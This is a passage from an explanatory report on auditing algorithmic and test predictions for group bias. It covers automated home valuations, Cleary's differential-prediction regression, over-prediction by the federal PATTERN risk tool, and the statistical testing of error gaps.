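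The equivalent for an audit of errors is to match people on their expected outcome. In the lending example, everybody's expected default rate is 10%, so everybody is in one stratum and the gap stays at 3 points. If simple injuries keep people off work for 10 days and complex ones for 40, the injured workers still fall into two strata and their gap remains zero. Matching this way distinguishes two cases that looked identical before.

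This method requires a trustworthy estimate of each person's expected outcome, and an auditor who has one has more or less built a rival system. If the records are biased, the estimates will be too. Jung and colleagues list further limits of their analysis. The police data show who had a weapon only among people whom officers frisked. The method also assumes that weapon risk is the only good reason for a frisk, and adding other reasons, such as location, can bring included-variable bias back in. Finally, a single number can hide a reversal across risk levels. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people when the risk was low, but less often when it was high.

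The economist Gary Becker suggested comparing how well the decisions turned out, a test that needs no controls. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably set a higher bar for them. Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A bank that lends to everyone with a chance above 90% applies the same bar to all, but its Black borrowers repay more often.

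Other remedies change the system instead of the audit. One is to train a model with group membership included, so that other variables don't absorb its effect, and then average each person's predictions over the possible groups. In Tenev's tests, such methods undid some of the simulated bias, but the results depended on whether the bias operated through a proxy for group membership. For example, if loan officers mark down everyone who applies from a certain neighbourhood, ethnicity adds nothing to the prediction once the model knows the neighbourhood, so averaging over ethnicity changes nothing.

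### Errors in automated home valuations

Home valuation is a hard case because almost every characteristic an auditor might hold equal has a racial history. Automated valuation models use past sales, property records and location to estimate what a home would sell for. US lenders use them alongside, and sometimes instead of, human appraisers. The recorded outcome is the sale price, so a positive error means the model over-valued the home.

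Researchers at the Urban Institute, a think tank, compared such estimates with sale prices in the Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, DC areas. The average error in dollars was larger in majority-white neighbourhoods, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert*. Brown and Engler (2023) report in *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* that the error as a share of the sale price was about twice as large in majority-Black neighbourhoods.

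These results are compatible because homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sell for less. The trade outlet DS News quotes the researchers' example of two estimates that are both $15,000 too low, one for a home that sold for $115,000 and one for a home that sold for $415,000. The researchers put the errors at 15% and 4%, which are shares of the estimates; as shares of the sale prices, they are 13.0% and 3.6%. A lender with a fixed sum at risk may care about the dollar error. The percentage error usually matters more to a family whose mortgage depends on the valuation, because lenders limit loans to a percentage of a home's value.

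An auditor might hold the sale price equal to see whether the percentage errors differ only because cheap homes are harder to value precisely, but that means matching on the outcome, and the price may itself reflect discrimination. Neal, Perry and Zhu's *To Err Is Automated* examined 2018 sales in Atlanta, including sales in redlined areas, which government maps had once graded as poor risks for lending. The average error was 12.5% in majority-white neighbourhoods, 31.1% in majority-Black ones and 43.1% in majority-Black ones with a history of redlining.

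After controlling for home values and other factors, Neal and colleagues still found errors 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas, or $8,453 on a home that sold for $148,296. They also found that redlining was associated with much lower prices. Because the 5.7-point estimate controls for home values, it excludes any effect redlining has on errors through prices. It is the right figure for judging whether the model works worse on equally priced homes, but it understates the whole effect of redlining.

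The condition of the property raises a similar problem. Buyers pay more for a house with a new roof, but valuation models have historically had no information on condition, as MReport notes in its account of the Urban Institute's work. Zhu, Neal and Young added data on condition and used machine learning in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, and still found larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods. Condition is not a neutral control either, because owners with less wealth and less access to credit find it harder to pay for repairs.

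These percentages are all absolute errors, so they can't show whether the models over-value or under-value homes. The limited evidence on direction suggests that the models' valuations in Black neighbourhoods are more erratic than consistently low. Mortgage Professional America reports that the three-city study found no systematic under-valuation in either kind of neighbourhood. Brown and Engler say that human appraisers mostly err on the low side in Black neighbourhoods, while the models' errors split more evenly between high and low. They think over-valuation usually does less harm than under-valuation, although it can leave an owner with a loan larger than the home's value.

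Veros, which sells a valuation model, found that racial composition had no effect on the model's median absolute error, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Its study controlled for the age and size of homes and how many were sold. Those could be the right controls, or they could absorb part of the difference in error size that the Urban Institute measured.

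Research on human appraisers shows how a gap can come from missing information. Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, found that appraisals were at least 23% more likely to fall below the agreed purchase price in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in neighbourhoods with no Black residents, after controlling for the appraiser's identity and other factors. The difference faded when the appraiser had worked in the area before or had many recent appraisals to consult.

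Comparisons like this treat the agreed price as the home's true value. Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, considers that reasonable in a competitive market. But he warns that a remaining gap is not evidence of discrimination, since neighbourhoods may differ in ways the data don't record. Some studies instead compare appraisals with a valuation model's estimates. Jackson is wary of that benchmark, and notes that the property website Zillow reportedly lost over half a billion dollars buying homes because it could not predict their values accurately.

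### How far are homes in Black neighbourhoods undervalued?

The best-known figure in this field comes from a 2018 study by Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger for the Brookings Institution. The median home value in majority-Black neighbourhoods was 55% below that in white ones. After the researchers controlled for 23 characteristics of the homes and their surroundings, such as the number of rooms, school test scores and commuting times, a gap of 23% remained. They estimated the loss at $48,000 per home, or $156 billion in total, and attributed it to anti-Black bias.

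This gap is in values, not prediction errors, but the two are closely related. Suppose a home worth $200,000 in a neighbourhood with few Black residents would be worth 23% less, $154,000, in a majority-Black one. A valuation model that used only the 23 characteristics would predict the same price for both, so its error would be $46,000 higher in the majority-Black neighbourhood. In an audit, the market undervaluation described in the study would appear as over-prediction by the model. Real valuation models also use location and past sales, so they can learn to predict the lower price. The error gap could then disappear while the low valuation remained.

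Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, argued that the study had confused race with social class. In March 2021 they compared neighbourhoods with similar incomes, which reduced the 23% figure to 16%. When they also dropped every original control except the share of households headed by single mothers, the figure fell to 9%.

Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* replied that the lower figures came mainly from discarding neighbourhoods with incomes below 70% or above 110% of the local median, which left out poor Black areas and rich white ones. Perry and Rothwell instead grouped all neighbourhoods by income and found a gap of at least 14% in every group and above 23% in some.

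AEI's own figures support the objection. The median majority-Black neighbourhood has an income of 58% of the local median, so the comparison left out more than half of such neighbourhoods. AEI could answer that poor Black areas have few equally poor white areas to compare with. Both points are fair, so the 16% applies only to middle-income neighbourhoods and can't replace a national estimate.

AEI later withdrew that critique and replaced it with one that used Brookings' own data and code. *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions* (Peter 2022) includes the results. Pinto and Peter kept all 23 controls and added the neighbourhood's average credit score and the share of mortgages that went to one adult instead of a couple. The table shows the remaining gap for two measures of home values.

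| Added controls | Gap in list prices | Gap in owners' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 22.3% |
| One-adult mortgages | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| Credit score | 5.1% | 12.8% |
| Both | 1.9% | 7.6% |

With more detailed credit data, the gap in list prices fell to about zero.

Brookings objects to both additions. The credit score is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell what goes into it. The mortgage variable is a proxy for race, since 70% of successful Black applicants apply alone, compared with 50% of white ones. Perry and Rothwell's alternative models gave gaps of 15% to 29%.

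Peter answers that the Federal Reserve has found that credit-scoring data are not a substitute for race, and that one of Brookings' original controls, the share of single mothers, is as closely correlated with the share of Black residents (0.58) as the mortgage variable is (0.57). That is a fair point. But the credit score has the strongest correlation on AEI's list, at −0.67, and controlling for it removes most of the gap in list prices.

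AEI's broader defence is that regression handles correlated variables, because adding credit scores would not shrink the race coefficient if the scores had no explanatory power of their own. This addresses omitted-variable bias, but not the bias from controlling for a variable that itself reflects discrimination. Such a variable can still predict prices very well, as the diploma in *Griggs* could have predicted promotion. Peter himself accepts that lower incomes and credit scores partly reflect past racism.

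AEI has better evidence that the original controls left something out. Peter reports that in neighbourhoods less than 1% Black, homes were worth 51% less where the average credit score was 675 than where it was 750, even after the 23 controls. In Jacksonville, Florida, 80% of these neighbourhoods are on or near the water, which no control captured. Brookings responds that a class effect in white areas doesn't rule out a race effect elsewhere, and that controlling for income and education cut the gap for Latino neighbourhoods from 15% to 3% but left the gap for Black neighbourhoods at 23%.

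A waterfront belongs among the controls, because buyers pay for it. Controlling for residents' credit scores is harder to justify. Buyers can't see the scores, so they matter either as a stand-in for things like upkeep or as a measure of what residents can afford, which discrimination may have reduced. The 23% therefore probably overstates the effect of race on the price of identical homes, and AEI's near-zero figure probably leaves out some of that effect along with the effect of class. Brookings now says it does not know precisely what explains the gap, and AEI now says it never meant to offer a rival estimate.

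### What US rules require lenders to test

Six federal agencies have set quality standards for valuation models that lenders use for mortgages on people's main homes. According to CFPB's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity*, lenders must have policies and controls to ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law.

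The agencies did not explain how to test for discrimination, although some commenters had asked for guidance. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Finalize Automated Valuation Model Rule* (2024) describes the rule as leaving lenders to choose an approach that fits their business. A lender can therefore decide whether to measure errors in dollars or percentages, whether to keep their signs, and which characteristics to hold equal.

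The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), and still appears to be in force in 2026. A resolution to cancel the Federal Reserve's part of it went to a House committee in February 2025, and congress.wiki, an unofficial bill tracker, lists no progress since.

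## Over-prediction at the same score

Researchers who study school and hiring tests usually compare members of two groups who got the same score and check whether they went on to do equally well. If the groups' average outcomes differ at the same score, the score has differential prediction.

Comparing groups at the same score uses only their outcomes, so an auditor can test a score that isn't a forecast in any units, such as a risk tool's points total, without first converting it into a predicted grade or a probability. But like any error gap, the test misses over-prediction that both groups share.

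### Cleary's study of college grades

The standard method goes back to T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at ETS who studied whether the SAT, the US college entrance test, predicted grades equally well for Black and white students. In her 1966 report *Test Bias*, published as a journal article in 1968, she called a test biased for a subgroup if it led to "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for the subgroup's members.

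Cleary measured errors from a common regression line, fitted to both groups together, so the errors average zero overall. This makes it safe to assume that an unbiased system would have a mean error of zero for the protected group, an assumption that is faulty when the errors don't average zero overall.

Cleary struggled to find integrated colleges with enough Black students, and most colleges kept no record of race. At the first of the three colleges in the study, two people independently classified students by race from identification photographs, and a third settled disagreements. A list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, served as a check. Cleary compared the Black students with a random sample of white students and with a second white sample matched on curriculum and class, in case differences in what students studied explained any gap.

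The groups' regression lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did differ at the third college, in the southwest, where the common line over-predicted Black students' grades. Cleary concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students there, but warned that results from three colleges could not support a general conclusion.

### Reading the regression

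The modern form of the test is a single equation:

outcome = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × protected + *d* × score × protected

"Protected" is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for the comparison group. The comparison group's line has intercept *a* and slope *b*, and the protected group's has intercept *a* + *c* and slope *b* + *d*. At any given score, the protected group's average outcome is therefore higher than the comparison group's by *c* + *d* × score. A higher outcome means a lower error, so the sign flips:

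error gap at a given score = −(*c* + *d* × score)

| Coefficients | Protected group's predictions, relative to the comparison group's |
|---|---|
| *c* = 0, *d* = 0 | No differential prediction |
| *c* negative, *d* = 0 | Too high by the same amount at every score |
| *c* positive, *d* = 0 | Too low by the same amount at every score |
| *d* not zero | The gap changes with the score and may change direction |

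When the slopes differ, *c* is the difference between the groups at a score of zero, and there may be no students with that score. Suppose *c* is +6 marks and *d* is −0.2. Compared with predictions for the comparison group, those for the protected group are 2 marks too low at a score of 20 and 6 marks too high at a score of 60. An auditor who looked only at *c* would report under-prediction. Subtracting the average score from everyone's score before fitting the equation makes *c* the difference at the average score. If the average is 50, *c* becomes 6 − 0.2 × 50 = −4.

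### A gap from measurement error alone

Intercepts can differ even when test scores and college marks work the same way for everyone. Suppose that, in both groups, a student's test score is true ability plus luck, and the student's later college mark equals true ability. The protected group averages 40 and the comparison group 60. The score's reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores within each group comes from ability and the rest from luck.

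Take two students who both scored 50. The one in the protected group is 10 points above that group's average, and we should expect 80% of the 10 points to be ability. The other is 10 points below the comparison group's average, and the same reasoning applies:

Protected group: 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48

Comparison group: 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52

Their expected marks differ by (1 − reliability) × (difference between the group averages) = 0.2 × 20 = 4. The gap would double if each point of ability were worth two marks, and there would be no gap if the score were perfectly reliable. The gap is the same at every score, so the regression gives *c* = −4 and *d* = 0. One common line must over-predict for the lower-scoring group relative to the other.

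The raw error gap is smaller than the 4-mark gap at the same score. If the groups are the same size and scores within each have a standard deviation of 10, the common least-squares line is 5 + 0.9 × score. It predicts an average mark of 41 for the protected group, whose true average is 40, and 59 for the comparison group, whose true average is 60. The mean errors are +1 and −1, a gap of 2 marks. A composition effect offsets the other 2 marks, because the line's errors rise with the score within each group and the comparison group has higher scores.

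Calling this test biased would be odd, because students whose true ability is 50 average a score of 50 in both groups. An auditor who matched students on the outcome would therefore find no gap. The opposite happened in the earlier mock-exam example, where the gap appeared only when the auditor matched on the outcome. Random error produces these misleading gaps when it is in the variable that the auditor holds equal. Luck in the college marks would not affect Cleary's test, because it averages out among students with the same score.

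An auditor who knows the score's reliability can calculate the gap to expect from measurement error and subtract it. Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, cite a 2019 study of college admissions in which nearly a quarter of the statistically significant intercept differences stopped being significant after the analysis allowed for measurement error.

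Unequal reliability also makes the slopes differ. If the score's reliability were 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other, the two lines in the example would have slopes of 0.8 and 0.6, even though ability affected marks equally in both groups.

### What the score leaves out

A second innocent cause is a missing predictor. Suppose an advanced school course adds 10 marks to a student's college result but isn't part of the score. If 70% of comparison students and 40% of protected students at every score took the course, protected students will average 3 marks less than comparison students with the same score. The regression will show this as over-prediction. Adding the course to the equation removes the gap, but the auditor must decide whether to control for a course that the groups had unequal access to.

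Measurement error always produces over-prediction for the lower-scoring group, but a missing predictor can produce either over-prediction or under-prediction. Aguinis and Culpepper mention the tutoring and mentoring that some colleges offer to under-represented students. If this support raises the students' grades, a formula that ignores it will under-predict those grades.

Course choice can also lead to over-prediction. According to figures they cite, average grades are 3.36 in education and 2.78 in chemistry. A formula that ignores a student's subject will therefore tend to over-predict grades for a group that takes more chemistry.

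### The dispute over college and hiring tests

Most early studies agreed with Cleary's result from the southwest. They found small differences in intercepts, none in slopes, and over-prediction of Black students' performance. *Test Bias* (Temp, 1971) examined 13 integrated institutions, particularly whether formulas suited to white students would instead under-predict Black students' performance.

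Aguinis and Culpepper have disputed the consensus since 2010, when they and a colleague simulated almost 16 billion samples of test scores. They concluded that the standard regression tends to miss real differences in slope and to show intercept differences in favour of minority groups where none exist. One would expect the second fault from the example with averages of 40 and 60.

Two researchers at the College Board, which owns the SAT, replied with real data on more than 475,000 students and again found over-prediction for Black students. Aguinis, Culpepper and their colleague reanalysed those data in 2016. They found that the differences varied between colleges more than sample size and other statistical causes could explain, so a result from one college may not hold at another.

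Colleges see grades only for the students they admit, and employers see performance only for the people they hire. These people's scores usually vary less than all applicants' scores, a problem called range restriction. In 2020, Berry and colleagues found that ability tests often under-predict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. In 2023, Berry, with Sackett and Zhang, used other data, did not correct the difference in test scores for range restriction, and found over-prediction. Researchers still disagree about whether to apply that correction, which can change whether a study finds under-prediction or over-prediction.

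In their latest analysis, Aguinis and Culpepper compared three equations: one with the score alone, one with a group term added, and one with both a group term and a different slope for each group. They compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient. The third equation did best in all 247 samples of Black and white students and all 264 samples of Latino and white students.

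That is strong evidence that the lines differ in slope. But the criterion isn't measured in grade points, so a better result on it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter or which group it helps. Aguinis and Culpepper answer that a small average difference is no consolation to an applicant whom a college rejected because of under-prediction. This is true, but it doesn't show how often under-prediction happens.

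Even a clear finding of over-prediction doesn't show that a test is fair. Aguinis and Culpepper also report that Black students scored almost a third of a standard deviation lower on the SAT's mathematics section than white students with the same underlying ability. By itself, this gap would lead the test to under-predict Black students' performance, because they are more able than their scores indicate. If a college still finds over-prediction, other causes must be outweighing this fault in the test.

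### PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk tool

Over-prediction may help a student get into college, but it can delay a prisoner's release. The First Step Act of 2018 required US federal prisons to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending, which they do with a tool called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The Act also required the Justice Department to review the assessment system every year, including its racial and ethnic neutrality.

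PATTERN adds up points for up to 15 items, none of which is race. It scores men and women separately, and each sex has one tool for general re-arrest and another for violent re-arrest. On the general tool for men, being under 26 adds 35 points, a long criminal record adds up to 40, and completing 11 or more programmes subtracts 12. Totals run from −22 to 109.

The fullest recent audit is the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), published by the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. It covers 40,293 people (35,136 men and 5,157 women) who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. The agency's consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, used prison records to calculate each person's score on the tool, known as PATTERN. Within three years of release, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had a "general" re-arrest,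 which means any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, or a return to federal prison. Prisons began using PATTERN only in January 2020, after these people had left, so the scores could not have affected how long they served.

PATTERN's overall accuracy was good by the standards of the field. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later re-arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, so random scores would give 0.5. For the last score before release, PATTERN's AUC was between 0.745 and 0.776, depending on the tool and the length of follow-up.

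AUC measures only ranking, so it can't reveal differential prediction. Adding 20 points to every Black man's score would not change the AUC among Black men.

### Who PATTERN over-predicts

The consultants tested for differential prediction using logistic regression, a method for yes/no outcomes, with white people as the benchmark. They fitted equations with group alone, score alone, both together, and both plus their product. The table gives the results, in percentage points, from the equation with group and score but not their product. The signs are reversed from the review's, so a positive figure means PATTERN over-predicts for the group relative to white people with the same score.

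| Group | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +6.6 | +7.9 | −4.9 | −1.6 |
| Hispanic | +4.3 | +4.4 | −1.3 | −0.9* |
| Asian | +9.3 | +9.9* | +2.1* | +3.3* |
| Native American | −12.5 | −11.1 | −1.4* | −2.2* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Every group has the same benchmark, so the figures can be subtracted from one another. A Black man is about 19 percentage points less likely to be re-arrested than a Native American man with the same general score, which is much larger than the difference between either group and white men. The slopes mostly did not differ significantly, so a single figure for each group is a fair summary. The estimates for Asian women are very uncertain because there were only 96 of them.

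The result for Black women is visible without a regression. Their average general score was 20.5, almost the same as white women's 20.3, but 26.6% of them were re-arrested, compared with 34.2% of white women. Black men were re-arrested more often than white men, at 50.0% against 43.2%. But their average score was also 13 points higher, 42.8 against 29.8, and a gap of that size implies a larger difference in re-arrest than the one observed.

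The review also includes counts that allow a simpler comparison. PATTERN sorts people into four risk levels, and these are the three-year general re-arrest rates for men in each:

| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 11.8% |
| Low | 32.3% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Medium | 63.1% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 53.3% | 77.9% |
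| High | 80.4% | 75.6% | 75.7% | 80.3% | 87.4% |

Black men had a lower rate of new arrest or return to prison than white men at every risk level. Weighting the four gaps by the share of Black men at each level gives 4.9 points, less than the regression's 6.6. The levels are broad, and Black men probably have higher scores than white men within the same level, so matching on the level understates the gap. More than half of the Native American men rated "Low" risk had a new arrest or returned to prison, so the rating clearly means something different for them.

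The gap for Black men has grown. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found no significant difference on the general tool for men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, then over-prediction of 2 points for 2016 and 3 for 2017. Changes in arrest rates over time may have contributed to this trend, but they can't fully explain the over-prediction for Black women, which was already present in the data PATTERN's developers used to build it. Across all tools, groups and years, 28 of the review's 48 tests were significant.

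Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, also found over-prediction for some groups and under-prediction for others. They call their study the first external validation of PATTERN, but two of the three researchers are the consultants who carry out the government's reviews, so the study is not an independent check on those reviews.

### Could measurement error explain the gaps?

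Measurement error makes a common line over-predict for the group with the lower average score. On the general tool, Black men have a higher average than white men, so measurement error alone would make PATTERN under-predict their risk relative to white men's. Without measurement error, the over-prediction for Black men would probably be even larger than 6.6 points. The same argument applies to Hispanic men, who average 33.7. Black women have almost the same average as white women, so measurement error should produce hardly any gap between them.

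The direction of the gap does fit for Asian men, who have a low average (22.9) and over-prediction, and for Native American men, who have a high average (45.6) and under-prediction, but the size doesn't fit for either group. Judging by the re-arrest rates at each level, each additional point on the men's general tool goes with roughly one percentage point more risk. If the score's reliability were 0.8, a point of true score would go with 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 percentage points. The expected gap for Native American men would be 0.2 × 15.8 × 1.25, or about 4 points, which is a third of the actual 12.5. For Asian men, it would be less than 2 points out of 9.3. The reliability would have to be below 0.6 to fully explain either gap.

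Measurement error is a more plausible explanation on PATTERN's violent tool, though it fits the results for Native American men less well. If the scores are noisy, the tool should under-predict for groups with higher average scores. It does under-predict for Black men, who average 26.6 compared with 18.2 for white men. But Native American men average 32.3, so their under-prediction should be larger still, and it is only 1.4 points.

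The National Institute of Justice found in 2021 that for more than 20% of people in custody, the risk level staff had worked out by hand differed from the one a computer calculated. Those errors affected prisoners, but they can't have affected the gaps in the table, because the consultants calculated the scores themselves. Errors in the underlying records could still have affected the gaps.

The over-prediction of Black people's risk is therefore more likely to come from missing predictors, or from items whose weights suit some groups better than others. Another possibility is that arrests are a flawed measure of reoffending.

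### What a score decides

Prisoners whose offences don't disqualify them can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments earn 15. The credits count toward early supervised release or a move to a halfway house or home confinement. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit office, people at medium or high risk must petition the warden to use their credits.

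For men, the line between low and medium risk on the general tool falls between 39 and 40 points. The gap of 6.6 percentage points corresponds to roughly six points on the score, so Black men who score 40 to 45 are classed as medium risk even though their risk is about the same as that of white men who score 34 to 39, who are classed as low. A prisoner's overall level is the higher of the general and violent levels, so a low general score doesn't lower the overall level of someone with a high violent score.

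Only 57% of the men and 88% of the women in the review's data were legally eligible to earn the extra credit. The review gives separate AUCs for eligible people but not separate gaps, so the over-prediction among those whose release depends on the score could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

The attorney general moved the boundaries between risk levels in 2022, which reduced racial differences in who ended up at each level. The change could not reduce differential prediction at a given score, because each person's score and risk stayed the same.

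### Building the test into the formula

One repair would be to add a term for race to the formula that lowered a Black man's score by about six points, but the formula would then score people differently because of their race. Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque instead tried to reduce the gap by changing the weights on the other items (*Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, conference presentation, 2025).

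A normal logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the deviance, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. Hester and colleagues minimised this instead:

deviance + *λ* × *F*

Here *F* is the test statistic from a version of Cleary's regression. It is near zero when Black and white people with the same score have the same re-arrest rate, and grows as their rates diverge. This version uses flexible curves instead of straight lines, so it can also detect gaps that appear only in part of the score range. A larger *λ* puts more weight on equal rates and less on accuracy.

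Without further limits, such a method can produce perverse weights, for instance by treating a more serious criminal record as a sign of lower risk. Hester and colleagues therefore required risk to rise with a more serious record and fall with more participation in rehabilitation programmes.

The penalty improved calibration within racial groups, meaning that the same score went with more similar re-arrest rates. The cost in accuracy was small:

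| Group | AUC, PATTERN | AUC, with penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Black | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
| Hispanic | 0.77 | 0.75 | −0.02 |
| Native American | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.01 |

An overall drop of 0.01 means that, among 100 pairs, each with one person who was re-arrested and one who was not, the new formula ranks about one more pair wrongly. That seems a small loss of accuracy in exchange for scores that mean more nearly the same thing in each group, given that the tool affects months of people's lives.

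Predicting the average re-arrest rate for everyone would not be fair by Hester and colleagues' own definition. If every man had the same score, Black men with that score would still have a re-arrest rate of 50.0% and white men 43.2%. Hester and colleagues nevertheless call this prediction perfectly fair but useless, and warn that demanding perfect calibration would reduce the model to it. Removing the gap requires a score that captures the real differences in risk between the groups, so discarding information can make calibration worse.

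The Justice Department has not adopted such a formula. Officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution and that it was too early to say whether they could use reconvictions instead of arrests as the outcome. GAO still named the August 2024 review as the latest, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons listed no newer one for PATTERN. The next review was due to cover people released in fiscal 2020, the first group to include prisoners whose PATTERN scores could have affected their release.

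## Testing the gap: hypotheses, uncertainty and thresholds

Chance contributes to any error gap measured on a limited number of people, such as the 96 Asian women in the PATTERN review. A significance test measures how surprising a result would be if a starting assumption, called the null hypothesis, were true. An audit can go wrong by testing the wrong assumption.

### The right null hypothesis

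A test for group bias should use the null hypothesis that the error gap is zero, not that the protected group's own mean error is zero.

Suppose a system predicts exam marks for 400 protected students and 1,600 comparison students. The mean errors are +5.0 and +4.0 marks, and the errors have a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. The standard error of a mean is the typical amount by which chance moves it, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. That is 20 / √400 = 1.0 for the protected group and 20 / √1,600 = 0.5 for the comparison group. Chance affects both means, so the standard error of the gap combines the two:

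√(1.0² + 0.5²) = 1.12

The *t* statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error. The *p*-value is the probability of a *t* at least that far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. In samples this large, a *t* above about 2 or below about −2 has a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Null hypothesis | Estimate | Standard error | *t* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
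| Protected group's mean error is zero | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | below 0.000001 |
| Comparison group's mean error is zero | 4.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | below 0.000001 |
| Error gap is zero | 1.0 | 1.12 | 0.9 | 0.37 |

If we read the first two rows as tests of bias, they would give overwhelming evidence of bias against both groups. The test of the gap shows that if the system's average error were the same for both groups, chance would still produce a difference of a mark or more in 37% of audits like this one.

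### Significant for one group but not the other

Testing each group's mean error against zero and comparing the verdicts doesn't show whether the groups differ. Suppose the mean errors are 2.5 and 1.5, each with a standard error of 1.0. The protected group's error is significant (*t* = 2.5) and the comparison group's isn't (*t* = 1.5), so the auditor concludes that the system over-predicts only for the protected group. But the gap is 1.0 and its standard error is √2 = 1.41, which gives a *t* of 0.7, so the difference between the groups isn't significant.

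The statistician Andrew Gelman has written about this mistake for two decades. In *the difference* (2005), he reported seeing it in a political scientist's talk and a psychologist's paper within a couple of weeks. The mistake can also occur when the *p*-values are not close to 0.05. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) showed that *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2 correspond to *t* statistics of about 2.8 and 1.3. If the two estimates have equal standard errors, their difference is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.4, which is easily compatible with chance.

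*When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, describes a well-known case. Researchers concluded that having older brothers, but not older sisters, makes men more likely to be gay, because only the number of older brothers had a significant effect. They had not tested whether the two effects differed.

Comparing two groups' confidence intervals by eye can miss a significant gap between their mean errors. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of an estimate. Mean errors of 5.0 and 2.0, each with a standard error of 1.0, have intervals of 3.0 to 7.0 and 0.0 to 4.0, which overlap even though the gap of 3.0 is significant (*t* = 2.1). Wang, in *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning*, therefore recommends calculating one interval for the gap itself.

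### Unequal scatter

With *s* for the standard deviation of a group's errors and *n* for its size, the standard error of the gap is:

√(*s*₁² / *n*₁ + *s*₀² / *n*₀)

This is the basis of Welch's test, which Wang recommends as the default. An older test pools the two standard deviations into one, which can mislead when a small group has more scattered errors. If the protected students' errors had a standard deviation of 40, the formula would give a standard error of 2.06, but pooling would give 1.41. Pooling would make a gap of 3 marks look significant (*t* = 2.1) when it isn't (*t* = 1.5).

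Gursoy and Kakadiaris use a permutation test because Welch's test assumes that errors follow a bell curve. That assumption matters little with hundreds of people in each group, unless a few extreme errors dominate the average. The permutation test shuffles the group labels at random thousands of times and recalculates the gap each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one.

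Shuffling assumes that without group bias, the two groups' errors would have the same scatter as well as the same mean. With standard deviations of 40 and 20, the shuffled gaps would have a standard deviation of only 1.41, the same as the standard error in the pooled test. The auditor would then find a "significant" gap about 18% of the time when the true gap was zero. Calculating Welch's *t* instead of the raw gap for every shuffle largely fixes this.

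The bootstrap is another general method. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from each group, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these gaps serves as a 95% confidence interval.

### Cases that are not independent

All these methods understate the uncertainty if they treat related cases as independent. Suppose the 400 protected cases were four essays from each of 100 students, and errors on the same student's essays had a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the group's mean error would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, so its standard error would rise from 1.0 to 1.58.

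The remedy is to resample or shuffle students instead of individual essays, keeping each student's essays together. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o categorize 8,479 chat messages from only 431 people, who worked in teams of four. To measure uncertainty, they resampled teams, then people within each team, and kept all of each chosen person's messages.

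Misjudging which cases are independent can make the evidence for a gap look much stronger than it is. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) divided 250,000 records into 250 parts, tested models on each part in turn, and ran *t*-tests on the 250 results. One model was 0.7 percentage points more accurate for white people than for Black people, with a *t* of 14. But even if all 250,000 records were independent and half belonged to each group, the standard error would be about 0.18 points and *t* would be about 4, less than a third of the reported value.

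### How matching changes the standard error

When an auditor sorts people into strata, each stratum's gap has its own standard error. To get the standard error of the matched gap, the auditor squares each stratum's standard error, multiplies it by the square of the stratum's weight, adds up the results and takes the square root.

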